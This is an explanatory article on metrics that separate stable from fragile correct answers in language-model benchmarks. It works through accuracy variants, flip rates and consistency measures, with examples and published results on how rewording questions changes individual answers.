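# Robust-accuracy metrics: separating stable from fragile correct answers in language models

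## What does a benchmark score leave out when each question is asked once?

To measure robust accuracy, testers put each question to a language model in several equivalent forms and count how many of its correct answers stay correct across them. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, gave BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018, some unfinished sentences about the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw. After "was born in", the model's top answer was Amsterdam, which is right. After "is native to", it was Madagascar. For a third sentence, with a gap before "-born person", it was Luxembourg. A tester who used only one of these sentences would have concluded either that the model knew Pauw's birthplace or that it didn't, depending on which sentence they chose.

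BERT-large is tiny by present standards, and stronger models lose fewer answers this way, but they still lose some. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to write rewordings that keep a question's meaning but provoke errors, then tried it on models that had answered the original question correctly. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had 5,437 correct answers on a set of simple factual questions. For about 26% of them, at least one of five rewordings drew a wrong answer. The figure for Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, was about 87%. Because the program was trained to provoke errors, these figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see one, but they do show that both models can fail on rewordings of questions they first answered correctly.

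### How a benchmark produces its score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Each question is an *item*, and it remains the same item when reworded. The *prompt* is the full text the model receives, including the question and any instructions, answer options or worked examples. The *answer key* records which answers count as correct.

Grading depends on the type of question. For multiple choice, the usual method is to compute the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation of the question, and to treat the most probable option as the model's answer (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*). For open questions, the grader compares the model's text with the answer key or has a second language model judge it. *Headline accuracy* is the share of items the model answers correctly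 when each is asked once, in its original form. A model that gets 800 of 1,000 items right has a headline accuracy of 80%.

Whoever writes a benchmark question picks one wording out of many that would have worked, and the wording of the answer key is just as arbitrary. Janeiro and colleagues give the example of Portuguese, where a bus is an *ônibus* in Brazil and an *autocarro* in Portugal. A model trained mostly on Brazilian text may assign the first word a higher probability. Its score then depends on which word the benchmark uses, even though its knowledge of what a bus is doesn't change.

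A correct answer shows only that the model could handle the question in that phrasing, as Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger point out in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024). A wrong answer is ambiguous too. They compare it to a child getting a word problem wrong when the solution is 7 + 7. The teacher can't yet tell whether the child had trouble with the arithmetic or with the story around it. The teacher could find out by rewording the problem, but a standard benchmark includes only one phrasing of each question.

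### Taking chance out of the answer

A language model can answer the same prompt with Amsterdam one time and Rotterdam the next, so researchers have to remove this variation before they can attribute a changed answer to the wording. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and chat products commonly draw one at random according to those probabilities. Under *deterministic decoding*, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time.

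Yu and colleagues switched off random sampling in the models they tested, so a different answer to a reworded question had to come from the rewording. They left sampling on in the program that wrote the rewordings, where variety was welcome. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also used deterministic decoding in *Same Question, Different Answers*, which tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions.

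A limitation of this method is that it records only the model's top answer. If a model gives Amsterdam 51% and Rotterdam 49% under one wording, and the reverse under another, the tester records a lost answer even though the probabilities have barely changed. Drawing many answers from a single prompt would show how close the probabilities are, but not how they change with other wordings. Faghih and colleagues regard the two kinds of test as complementary.

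### Four ways to ask the same thing

Researchers have varied benchmark questions in many ways, but four kinds of change matter most here. None of them should alter the correct answer.

- Rewording changes the sentence and keeps the request. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) contains a word problem about Roger, who has 68 dollars, spends 47 on a game and wants to buy toys at 7 dollars each. In the reworded version, the clause "If he spent 47 bucks" becomes a separate statement.
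- Option order applies to multiple choice. Cardiff is option A in one version and option C in another, so the correct letter changes while the correct answer does not.
- The order of worked examples matters because many prompts open with a few solved questions that show the model what to do. A prompt might show a solved addition and then a solved subtraction, or the subtraction first.
- Language is the largest change of the four. "What is the capital of Wales?" becomes "¿Cuál es la capital de Gales?"

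Janeiro and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues in which superficial formatting choices changed scores by up to 76 points.

A *variant* is any form of an item that should have the same correct answer. An item's *perturbation set* is all the variants a tester puts to the model, including the original. A *stable correct answer* stays correct across the whole set, and a *fragile correct answer* is one that the model fails to give for at least one variant. Amsterdam was a fragile correct answer for BERT-large. Elazar and colleagues also print three wordings of a question about the capital of Wales. The model answered Cardiff to all three, so that answer was stable. A model can also repeat a wrong answer across variants. Asked in three wordings which company was behind Yahoo! Messenger, BERT-large named Microsoft each time.

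Whether an answer counts as stable depends on which variants the tester tried and whether they are really equivalent. A fourth wording might have changed the answer from Cardiff. Faghih and colleagues had a language model write rewordings, discarded those that shared too many words with the original, and ran two automatic checks that the meaning had been preserved. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs, they agreed with the automatic verdict in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. That agreement is high, but the remaining 2 to 8% is enough to matter when the effect under study is only a few percentage points.

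### Two models that both score 80%

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, each with many equivalent wordings. Model A gets 80 items right in every wording and the other 20 wrong in every wording. Model B gets each item right in 80% of that item's wordings.

Ask each item once. Model A scores 80. Model B also scores about 80, give or take a few points depending on which wordings the benchmark's authors happened to choose. Headline accuracy cannot tell the two apart. Now ask each item a second time, in a fresh wording picked at random. The expected results are these:

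| Result on the two wordings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 80 items | 64 items |
| Right, then wrong | 0 items | 16 items |
| Wrong, then right | 0 items | 16 items |
| Wrong both times | 20 items | 4 items |

Model B scores 80 again on the second round, but it has lost 16 correct answers and gained 16 others. A tester who ran the benchmark twice and compared the totals would not notice the change. The difference between the models appears only when someone tracks individual items from one wording to the next. Across all the wordings, Model A has 80 stable correct answers and Model B has none.

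Which model is better depends on how it is used. A user who could ask each question in many wordings and take the most common answer would get all 100 items right with Model B, but only 80 with Model A. For a user who asks once and acts on the reply, Model A has the advantage that its errors are always on the same items, so testing can find them.

Srikanth and colleagues draw the same contrast with five wordings per problem, and add a third case that mixes the two patterns. Most real models are mixtures of this kind. One result in Faghih and colleagues comes close to the exact cancellation in the table. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, answered 65 of 385 questions correctly in their original wording, on a test built around common misconceptions. The researchers then scored each question by the model's most frequent result across the different wordings. The total was again 65, but 22 of the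 original correct answers, about a third, had been replaced by 22 new ones. They report that 23% of the questions changed status, but about half of those changes did not affect accuracy because the model only moved between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) describes a less even exchange between right and wrong answers when two models of modest size answered reworded science questions. Rewording corrected a fair number of wrong answers but more often turned right answers wrong, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. Model B would not show this imbalance, because for it the original wording is just one draw among many. Such an imbalance suggests that the original wording had some advantage or that the rewordings had some defect.

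The difference between Model A and Model B also matters to philosophers, who widely hold that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. They call this requirement the safety condition. Model B's correct answers seem to fail it, since a trivial change of wording would have made one in five of them wrong.

### Early work on equivalent inputs

Researchers were checking language systems against equivalent inputs before today's chat models existed. Faghih and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Gan and Ng reworded questions from a reading-comprehension test and saw accuracy drop substantially. They also credit Ribeiro and colleagues with turning this kind of check into a general method of "invariance tests" in 2020.

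Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took a related approach in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They asked experts to make small edits to existing test items, usually edits that change the correct answer. One item pairs photographs with a true sentence about two chow dogs standing face to face. Changing "dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes the sentence false. A contrast set therefore tests whether a model notices changes that affect the answer, while a perturbation set tests whether it ignores changes that don't. Both are needed, because a program that answered "true" to everything would pass any test of rewording but fail when an edit made the sentence false.

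Gardner and colleagues also scored models by set, giving credit only if a model answered every member of the set correctly. On the photograph task, a model that scored 76.4% on the original test answered every member correctly in only 30.1% of the sets. They warned that such tests have only negative predictive power. Like tests of rewording, they can reveal a weakness but cannot rule one out, because nobody can write down every possible change to a question.

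Elazar and colleagues applied strict counting to factual knowledge in 2021, in the study that produced the Pauw example. They assembled 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker, and had experts check that the patterns for each relation meant the same thing. With one standard pattern per relation, BERT-large chose the right answer 48.1% of the time. When an answer counted only if every pattern produced it, the figure fell to 29.5%. The researchers had made the task easier by having the model choose from a list of plausible answers.

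They also measured consistency separately from correctness. Their simplest baseline always gave the most common answer for the relation, whatever the question was about. It was perfectly consistent but right 23.1% of the time, which shows why both measures are necessary. A year later, *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended the approach beyond English and found considerably lower consistency in the other languages.

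## How are stable and fragile correct answers counted?

Suppose a tester asks a model for five capital cities, wording each question four ways. In the table, 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Capital of | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wales | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Turkey | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
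| Canada | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the *per-item success rate* θ, the probability that the model answers the item correctly on a randomly drawn variant. The example assumes these four wordings are the only ones, so θ is the share of 1s in the row. In a real test, the wordings are a sample, so the share of 1s is an estimate of θ.

### Five accuracies from one set of answers

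In the formulas below, N is the number of items, x₀ is 1 if the model answered the original wording correctly and 0 if not, and a statement in square brackets equals 1 when true and 0 when false. Σ is the sum over all items.

| Metric | What it counts | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline accuracy | Items right in the original wording | Σ x₀ / N | 3/5 = 60% |
| Mean accuracy | Right answers over all variants | Σ θ / N | 11/20 = 55% |
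| Majority-vote accuracy | Items right in most variants | Σ [θ > ½] / N | 3/5 = 60% |
| All-correct accuracy | Items right in every variant | Σ [θ = 1] / N | 1/5 = 20% |
| Any-correct accuracy | Items right in at least one variant | Σ [θ > 0] / N | 4/5 = 80% |

Headline and majority-vote accuracy are both 60%, but the majority vote counts Canada as correct instead of Turkey. Of the three capitals the model got right in the original wording, only Cardiff is a stable correct answer.

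All-correct accuracy is never higher than mean accuracy, which is never higher than any-correct accuracy. For a single item, mean accuracy is θ, the share of its wordings answered correctly. All-correct scoring gives the item 1 if θ is 1 and 0 otherwise, which is never more than θ. Any-correct scoring gives it 1 if θ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, which is never less than θ. Averaging over items preserves this order. The three figures are equal only when every item is answered correctly in all its wordings or in none of them.

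Headline accuracy also lies between the all-correct and any-correct figures, as long as the perturbation set includes the original wording. If the tester leaves it out, headline accuracy may fall outside that range. On the three rewordings alone, every answer for Canada is correct, and all-correct accuracy rises from 20% to 40%.

Any-correct accuracy is the easiest of the five to overinterpret. Faghih and colleagues use it as an approximate ceiling on what a model knows, because a model writing free text is very unlikely to guess the right answer. That seems reasonable for open questions, but it fails for multiple choice. A model that guesses at random among four options each time will get at least one of four wordings right for 68% of items, but all four right for only 0.4%. BERT-large, which chose from a list, falls somewhere between open questions and multiple choice. Elazar and colleagues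 found that it answered correctly with at least one sentence pattern for 65.7% of facts, compared with a headline accuracy of 48.1%.

The result of a majority vote over several wordings of a question can depend on whether the vote counts answers or grades. Suppose a model is asked for Turkey's capital in five wordings and answers Ankara twice, and Istanbul, Izmir and Bursa once each. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, use the most frequent answer, which is Ankara, so the model is marked correct. Faghih and colleagues use the most frequent grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted), so the model is marked incorrect by three votes to two. A vote also needs a rule for ties. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of how option order affects one decision model, gives credit only when the correct option is the sole winner.

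### Choosing how strict to be

Many thresholds are possible between "most wordings" and "every wording", and Cavalin and colleagues let the tester choose. Their *minimum-consistency accuracy* is the share of items whose θ is at least a chosen level c. For the five capitals it is 80% at c = 0.25, 60% at c = 0.5 or 0.75, and 20% at c = 1, where it equals all-correct accuracy. The right level for claiming that the model *knows* something, if there is one, depends on what knowledge requires.

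They also plot this accuracy against c and measure the area under the curve. Over the full range from 0 to 1, the area equals mean accuracy, because each item counts toward the curve for every c up to its θ. The area alone therefore adds no new information, and in their experiments it was close to mean accuracy. Their final index multiplies the area by a measure of the curve's shape.

The threshold can change which model comes out ahead. Cavalin and colleagues gave eight models 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams, with the options in ten different orders. Two of the models compare as follows:

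| Model | Headline | Mean | Majority vote | All-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 70.3% | 65.9% | 72.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.6% | 56.8% | 57.8% | 39.0% |

The first model, which had extra training on medical text, is well ahead on the first three measures and also ranks first on the combined index. But the general-purpose model has more answers that stay correct in all ten option orders. The medical model would suit a hospital that could ask every question ten times and take a vote. If the hospital instead needs answers that don't depend on option order, the general-purpose model is better, though neither is good at this.

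### Counting the changes

A *flip rate* measures how often the answer, or its correctness, changes between variants. With a single rewording, it is enough to count the changes in correctness in each direction. Janeiro and colleagues report an English test in which rewording turned 149 right answers wrong and 102 wrong answers right. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, although the correctness of 251 answers changed.

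When a question has several rewordings, the tester has to decide how much change counts as a flip. Here are three possible rules, applied to the five capitals. The first column of results covers only the three items the model answered correctly in the original wording, and the second covers only the two it got wrong.

| An item flips if its correctness changes... | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
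|---|---|---|
| in at least one rewording | 2/3 = 67% | 1/2 = 50% |
| in the majority vote | 1/3 = 33% | 1/2 = 50% |
| in one rewording picked at random | 4/9 = 44% | 3/6 = 50% |

The same model has lost 67%, 33% or 44% of its original correct answers, depending on the rule. Yu and colleagues use the rule in the top row for their worst-case error rate, and Faghih and colleagues use the majority vote, so their published figures are not comparable.

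The result also depends on the denominator. If the tester divides the two lost items by all five, the top-left figure drops from 67% to 40%. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tested medical image models on reworded yes/no questions, counts every question, including those the model first got wrong, and records a flip if any rewording changes the answer. This rule gives a flip rate of 60% for the five capitals, since Australia, Turkey and Canada all have mixed rows. The researchers also compared every pair of wordings on 500 questions. The two measures correlated at 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order.

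Faghih and colleagues also report the *mismatch rate*, the share of all items where the original result differs from the majority vote. In this example, those items are Turkey and Canada, so the rate is 40%. They also report the share of items with more than one distinct result across the wordings, which is 60% in this example. If every result is either right or wrong, this share equals any-correct accuracy minus all-correct accuracy (80% − 20%).

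The share can be larger if the tester compares the answers themselves. A model that names Almaty as the capital of Kazakhstan for all four wordings is wrong but consistent. If it names Almaty three times and Shymkent once, its row is still 0000, but the model has given two different answers, and the share rises to 80%.

On a set of short factual questions, Faghih and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a headline accuracy of 38.3% and a majority-vote accuracy of 38.4%. The majority vote reversed 11.3% of the originally correct answers and corrected 7.2% of the others. Each change affected a little over 4% of all questions, so the two nearly cancelled out. The mismatch rate was 13.9%, higher than their sum, because the model also switched between answering wrongly and declining to answer. Its grade varied across wordings for 29.7% of questions. All-correct accuracy was 25.0%, so about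 two-thirds of the originally correct answers were stable.

### The chance that two wordings agree

Srikanth and colleagues proposed *paraphrastic consistency* (P_C) as a single measure of how much a result depends on phrasing. P_C is the probability that a model's answers to two wordings of the same item are either both right or both wrong.

It follows directly from θ. Pick an item and draw two of its wordings at random. The chance that both are right is θ², and the chance that both are wrong is (1 − θ)². These add up to 1 − 2θ(1 − θ). Writing E for the average over items gives

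P_C = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)].

In the example, Wales and Kazakhstan contribute nothing to the average, because θ(1 − θ) is zero when θ is 1 or 0. The other three contribute 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 each. The average over five items is 0.1125, so P_C is 0.775. (This allows the same wording to come up twice. With two different wordings each time the figure is 0.70, one sign of the bias that comes with small perturbation sets.)

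The quantity θ(1 − θ) is also the variance of a right-or-wrong result that comes out right with probability θ. That lets Srikanth and colleagues divide the total variance in correctness into two parts. If A is mean accuracy, the total is A(1 − A), and

A(1 − A) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is variation among wordings of the same item, and the second is variation among items, some of which are harder than others. For the five capitals, the equation is 0.2475 = 0.1125 + 0.135, so wording accounts for 45% of the variance. For the two models in the previous section that scored 80%, wording's share is 0% for Model A and 100% for Model B, which had the same success rate on every item.

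Measuring P_C requires many wordings of each problem, so the team paid crowd workers to reword 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems from four existing datasets, which produced 7,782 usable variants. In one kind of problem, the model is given a situation, a guess about it and a new fact, and decides whether the fact makes the guess more or less likely. For example, a woman is throwing a bowling ball, the guess is that she is getting a strike, and the new fact is that the ball falls in the gutter first.

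The rewordings were looser than strict paraphrases. Workers could change "The man got a discount" to "The man saved 10% with a coupon", because the reasoning and the correct answer stay the same. One researcher checked every variant, and three other people checked a sample of 100, with good agreement.

The models ranged from simple word-counting programs to a version of GPT-3. The table shows three of the results on problems like the bowling one, where guessing scores 50%. The last column comes from putting the published figures into the equations above.

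| Model | Mean accuracy | P_C | Share of variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 80.5% | 84.1% | 51% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3% | 88.0% | 24% |

RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, was the most accurate, but its results still differed between two wordings of the same problem about one time in ten. Srikanth and colleagues concluded that no model had both high accuracy and high consistency. These models are old and their numbers are only of historical interest, but the method works for any task with right and wrong answers. For example, Faghih and colleagues' pairwise mismatch equals 1 − P_C when they grade answers only as right or wrong. They report a mismatch of 0.08 for GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics, so its P_C is about 0.92.

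### Why consistency depends on accuracy

GPT-3 Curie was barely more accurate than chance, but its answers to two wordings of the same problem agreed 88% of the time. On another of the four datasets, a word-counting program had a P_C of 100% and an accuracy of 52.4%. When Srikanth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 5% or less of the available examples, it gave the same answer to every problem, so it was highly consistent but only about 50% accurate. It became less consistent as it learned to tell the problems apart.

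A very accurate model is necessarily consistent, because it makes too few errors for its repeated answers to disagree often. At mean accuracy A, the lowest possible P_C is 1 − 2A(1 − A), which occurs when θ is the same for every item. This floor is 50% for a model that is right half the time, 68% at an accuracy of 80%, and 90.5% at 95%. Comparing a P_C of 91% with one of 85% therefore means little without the two accuracies.

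Accuracy also puts a ceiling on the flip rate. Every mixed row contains at least one wrong answer. With m variants per item and accuracy A, there are m(1 − A) wrong answers per item on average, so the share of items with mixed rows can't exceed m(1 − A). At 95% accuracy and four variants, that is 20%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for reordered options and divides the flip rate by it to get a *scaled flip rate*. When the researchers measured accuracy on one group of items and flips on another, the two were about as closely related as before, so the link doesn't come only from computing both from the same answers.

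*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a U-shaped relation between accuracy and consistency across many models. Among models with over 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), while among smaller models they were less consistent (−0.51). The lowest possible value of P_C is also U-shaped, but P_C measures agreement in correctness, whereas the study counted how often the answers themselves stayed the same. The arithmetic therefore explains at most part of the result.

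*SCORE* (2025) also found that mean accuracy and consistency generally rise together, with exceptions. On competition mathematics, Llama-3 70B was 1.6 points more accurate than the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B but 1.7 points less consistent.

### Comparing models of equal accuracy

One way around the problem is to compare a model with hypothetical models that have the same accuracy. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) considers every possible way of distributing the model's right and wrong answers over the test. The model's *relative consistency* is the share of these arrangements with no more fully correct sets than the model has. A figure near 100% means that an equally accurate model would rarely get more sets fully correct by chance.

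They designed it mainly for sets of two. Suppose there are n pairs and the model got a answers right. The number of arrangements with exactly c fully correct pairs is

C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The first factor chooses the fully correct pairs. The second chooses which of the remaining pairs contain one right answer each, and the third allows that answer to be either member of the pair. Dividing by C(2n, a), the number of arrangements of any kind, gives the probability of c. Adding up the probabilities from the lowest possible c to the model's own gives its relative consistency.

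Their worked comparison uses 100 pairs, or 200 answers. One model gets 130 answers right and completes 45 pairs, meaning it gets both answers right. Another gets 150 right and completes 55. If the right answers were distributed at random, the first model would complete about 42 pairs on average and the second about 56. The first completes more pairs than expected by chance and the second slightly fewer, and their relative consistencies are 93.0% and 37.1%. Someone choosing a model to use should still take the second, because it gets more answers right and completes more pairs. Relative consistency is more useful to researchers studying which training methods encourage consistent answers.

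Johnson and Marasović then applied relative consistency to published results from Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets. A sentence-parsing model had answered every member correctly in 17.3% of the sets, and a reading comprehension model had done so in 17.6%. Because the parser had the higher accuracy, its relative consistency was close to 0%, while the reading model's was 97.8%.

The method scatters right answers at random, in effect comparing the real model with Model B. This assumes that all questions are equally hard, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge, which is a problem for rewordings. Two wordings of one question are usually about equally hard, so almost any real model will complete more sets than expected by chance.

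Their own results fit this. They tested eight versions of a question-answering model on passages containing a negation, pairing each passage with an edited one. Relative consistency ranged from 17% to 81% when the edit changed what was negated, but was 100% for all eight when the edit only paraphrased the negation. Relative consistency therefore can't rank these models on paraphrases, and the share of variance due to wording is probably the better measure for rewordings.

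Relative consistency can also be misleadingly high on very small tests. The five capitals have 11 right answers in 20 places and one complete row. Of the possible arrangements of those 11 answers, 67% have no complete row, 31% have one, and 1% have two. Relative consistency is therefore almost 99%, even though about a third of random arrangements have at least one complete row.

### One name for several quantities

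The literature has no settled vocabulary. Some of the names in use are these:

| Quantity | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| All-correct accuracy | "Consistent-Acc" (Elazar and colleagues); "reliable capability" (Faghih and colleagues); "consistency" (Johnson and Marasović) |
| Any-correct accuracy | "Succ-Objs" (Elazar and colleagues); "maximum capability" (Faghih and colleagues) |
| Share of items with more than one distinct answer | "flip rate" (*PSF-Med*, *Maya a1*); "non-determinism rate" (Faghih and colleagues) |

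"Non-determinism" is an especially confusing name, since it usually refers to a model giving different answers to an identical prompt.

In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train models to ignore the order of options and use the name "Consistent Accuracy" for two different metrics. When the model judges which of two texts is better, it gets credit only if it is right in both orders, which is all-correct accuracy. On questions with four options, it gets credit if its most frequent choice across all 24 orders is right, which is majority-vote accuracy. Seven right answers out of 24 can be enough if the other choices are spread evenly enough. "Consistency" also has two meanings in the paper. For judging, it is the share of pairs where both orders lead to the same choice. For four options, it is the share of the 24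 orders that lead to the most common choice.

Other scores don't measure correctness. *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) defines an Answer Consistency Score as 1 − (u − 1)/k, where k is the number of wordings and u is the number of distinct answers. A model that wrongly names Almaty as Kazakhstan's capital in response to all four wordings scores 1. The score also doesn't depend on how often each answer appears. Answering Canberra three times and Sydney once scores 0.75, and so does giving each answer twice. The paper gives the minimum as 0, but four different answers to four wordings score 0.25.

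## How many correct answers are lost when the question is reworded?

Rewording usually lowers a model's average accuracy by only a few points, but it changes the result on many more individual questions. The most detailed evidence comes from a July 2026 study of 13 models by Faghih and colleagues. They tested four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini), two Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen models from Alibaba.

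The questions came from four benchmarks: 1,129 from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 511 from TruthfulQA (the test of common misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 152 from MATH-500 (harder mathematics). The model that wrote the rewordings was given a random instruction each time, such as reordering the clauses, switching between active and passive voice, or sounding casual. GSM8K questions had about eight rewordings each.

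For mathematics, the researchers compared the final answer with the answer key, treating equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. For the factual questions, four language models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade counted only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI graders. This rule probably explains why the results cover only some of the questions, for example 405 of the 511 TruthfulQA questions for GPT-4.1.

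### Lost and gained answers

Mean accuracy stayed within 7.3 points of headline accuracy for every model on every benchmark, and usually within 5. The largest change was for Qwen-3 1.7B, whose accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 80.7% to 73.5%. But for some models, the majority vote across wordings gave a different result from the original wording on up to 23% of questions.

The counts below are calculated from the percentages Faghih and colleagues published. An answer is lost if it was right with the original wording but not in the majority vote, and gained if the reverse happened.

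| Model and benchmark | Right in original wording | Lost | Gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 309 of 405 | 18 | 13 | −5 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 219 of 419 | 29 | 31 | +2 |
| Llama-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 114 of 396 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 76 of 129 | 18 | 12 | −6 |

GPT-3.5 appears to have improved slightly, but it lost 29 correct answers. Llama-3 8B's accuracy didn't change, even though the model lost more than a fifth of its correct answers.

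Losses and gains also cancelled for the hypothetical Model B, and the same holds at any success rate θ. Given two random wordings of an item, a model is as likely to get the first right and the second wrong as the reverse, because each outcome has probability θ(1 − θ). Losses and gains should therefore be equal on average if the original wording is typical of all the ways to ask the question, however fragile the answers are.

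The remaining net change is mostly due to chance. If 50 answers change and each is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, the typical net change is about √50, or 7 answers, which is 0.7 percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions.

Under a majority vote, the model can gain only items it usually gets right and lose only items it usually gets wrong. The gains and losses still cancel if both kinds of item are about equally common, which seems to be roughly true of TruthfulQA.

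Gains and losses cancelled out much less on GSM8K, where mean accuracy fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Majority-vote accuracy rose by 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 and fell by less than mean accuracy for the other 12 models. For GPT-4.1, it fell by only 0.4 points, compared with 4.3 for mean accuracy, so most of that model's losses must have come from a minority of the wordings of each question.

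### The same pattern in other tests

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes an IBM tool that makes small edits to test questions, and previews a larger study that uses it. One edit replaces a word with another that people often confuse with it. When "of" became "off" in "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", one model changed its answer from wind, which is correct, to snow. On 1,172 school science questions, this edit barely changed any model's accuracy, but each model changed around fifty answers.

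The average change was −0.85 points, or about 10 questions. If all fifty changes affected correctness, roughly 30 correct answers were lost and 20 were gained. The preview doesn't name the models, and misspelling a word is a smaller change than rewording a question. It is still useful as a second case in which the average doesn't show most of the changes.

Flip rates have the opposite weakness, because a flip may not affect accuracy. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested four small models on 300 health questions and counted every changed answer as a flip, including a change from one wrong answer to another. When a false health claim was placed before each question, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 for GPT-4.1-nano.

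Those figures correspond to about 58 changed answers per model, with net losses of 18 and 24. Zhao and Yang infer that GPT-4.1-nano lost more correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B more often switched from one wrong answer to another. They may be right, but the totals would also fit if Qwen2.5-7B had changed more wrong answers to correct ones. The net losses also differ by only six answers out of 300.

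Adding a false claim also does more than reword a question, because it introduces misleading information, even with the researchers' warning attached. Their other test was closer to a rewording. Replacing medical terms with everyday words lowered the four models' scores by only 1.4 points on average. GPT-4.1-nano's overall score did not change, because it lost 2 points on one of the three datasets and gained 1 on each of the others.

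### What share of headline accuracy is fragile?

With all-correct accuracy, gains on other questions can't cancel out a lost answer. Faghih and colleagues report this metric for every model in their appendix. The difference between headline accuracy and all-correct accuracy, divided by headline accuracy, is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong under at least one rewording.

| Model and benchmark | Any-correct | Headline | All-correct | Fragile share |
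|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 49.2% | 38.3% | 25.0% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 31.0% | 19.8% | 7.6% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5, SimpleQA | 14.8% | 9.1% | 2.1% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 85.7% | 76.3% | 58.5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 72.2% | 56.6% | 40.2% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 69.0% | 52.3% | 29.8% | 43% |

Even the best of the three models lost about a quarter of its correct answers on one benchmark and a third on SimpleQA. The other two also lost a larger share on SimpleQA, where all three had far fewer correct answers to begin with. Many of those answers were probably ones the models could barely recall.

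A model can also lose a correct answer by declining to answer, which doesn't mislead the user as a wrong answer would. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o declined to answer 55.8% of the original questions and 63.6% of the reworded versions. Its share of wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 19.1%, and its share of correct answers fell from 19.8% to 17.4%. When it did attempt an answer, it was right slightly more often on the reworded versions (48%, up from 45%).

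The fragile share for mathematics is less certain, because the appendix contains two different all-correct figures. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the figure is 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another, while headline accuracy is 94.0% in both. The fragile share is 26% with the first figure and 7% with the second.

An all-correct accuracy of 70.0% fits the rest of the data better than 87.2%. Two random wordings of a question disagree at most half the time, so the study's average disagreement of 0.08 requires mixed results on at least roughly 16% of questions. Any-correct accuracy was 96.5%, so the lower figure implies mixed results on 26.5% of questions, and the higher one only 9.3%. Still, 26% may overstate the model's weakness, because one faulty rewording out of eight is enough to make an answer count as fragile.

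### Larger models and longer reasoning

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They ran each with and without *long reasoning*, in which the model writes out extended working before it answers. The fragile shares below are for TruthfulQA and are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Qwen-3 size | Headline | Fragile share | Headline with reasoning | Fragile share with reasoning |
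|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 20.4% | 58% | 21.3% | 58% |
| 1.7B | 16.9% | 59% | 53.1% | 36% |
| 4B | 35.7% | 53% | 67.5% | 28% |
| 8B | 47.4% | 33% | 72.9% | 16% |
| 14B | 62.6% | 34% | 76.1% | 15% |
| 32B | 65.2% | 32% | 81.8% | 15% |

Larger models lost a smaller share of their correct answers, but the improvement stopped at 8 billion parameters. Reasoning roughly halved the share for the three largest models.

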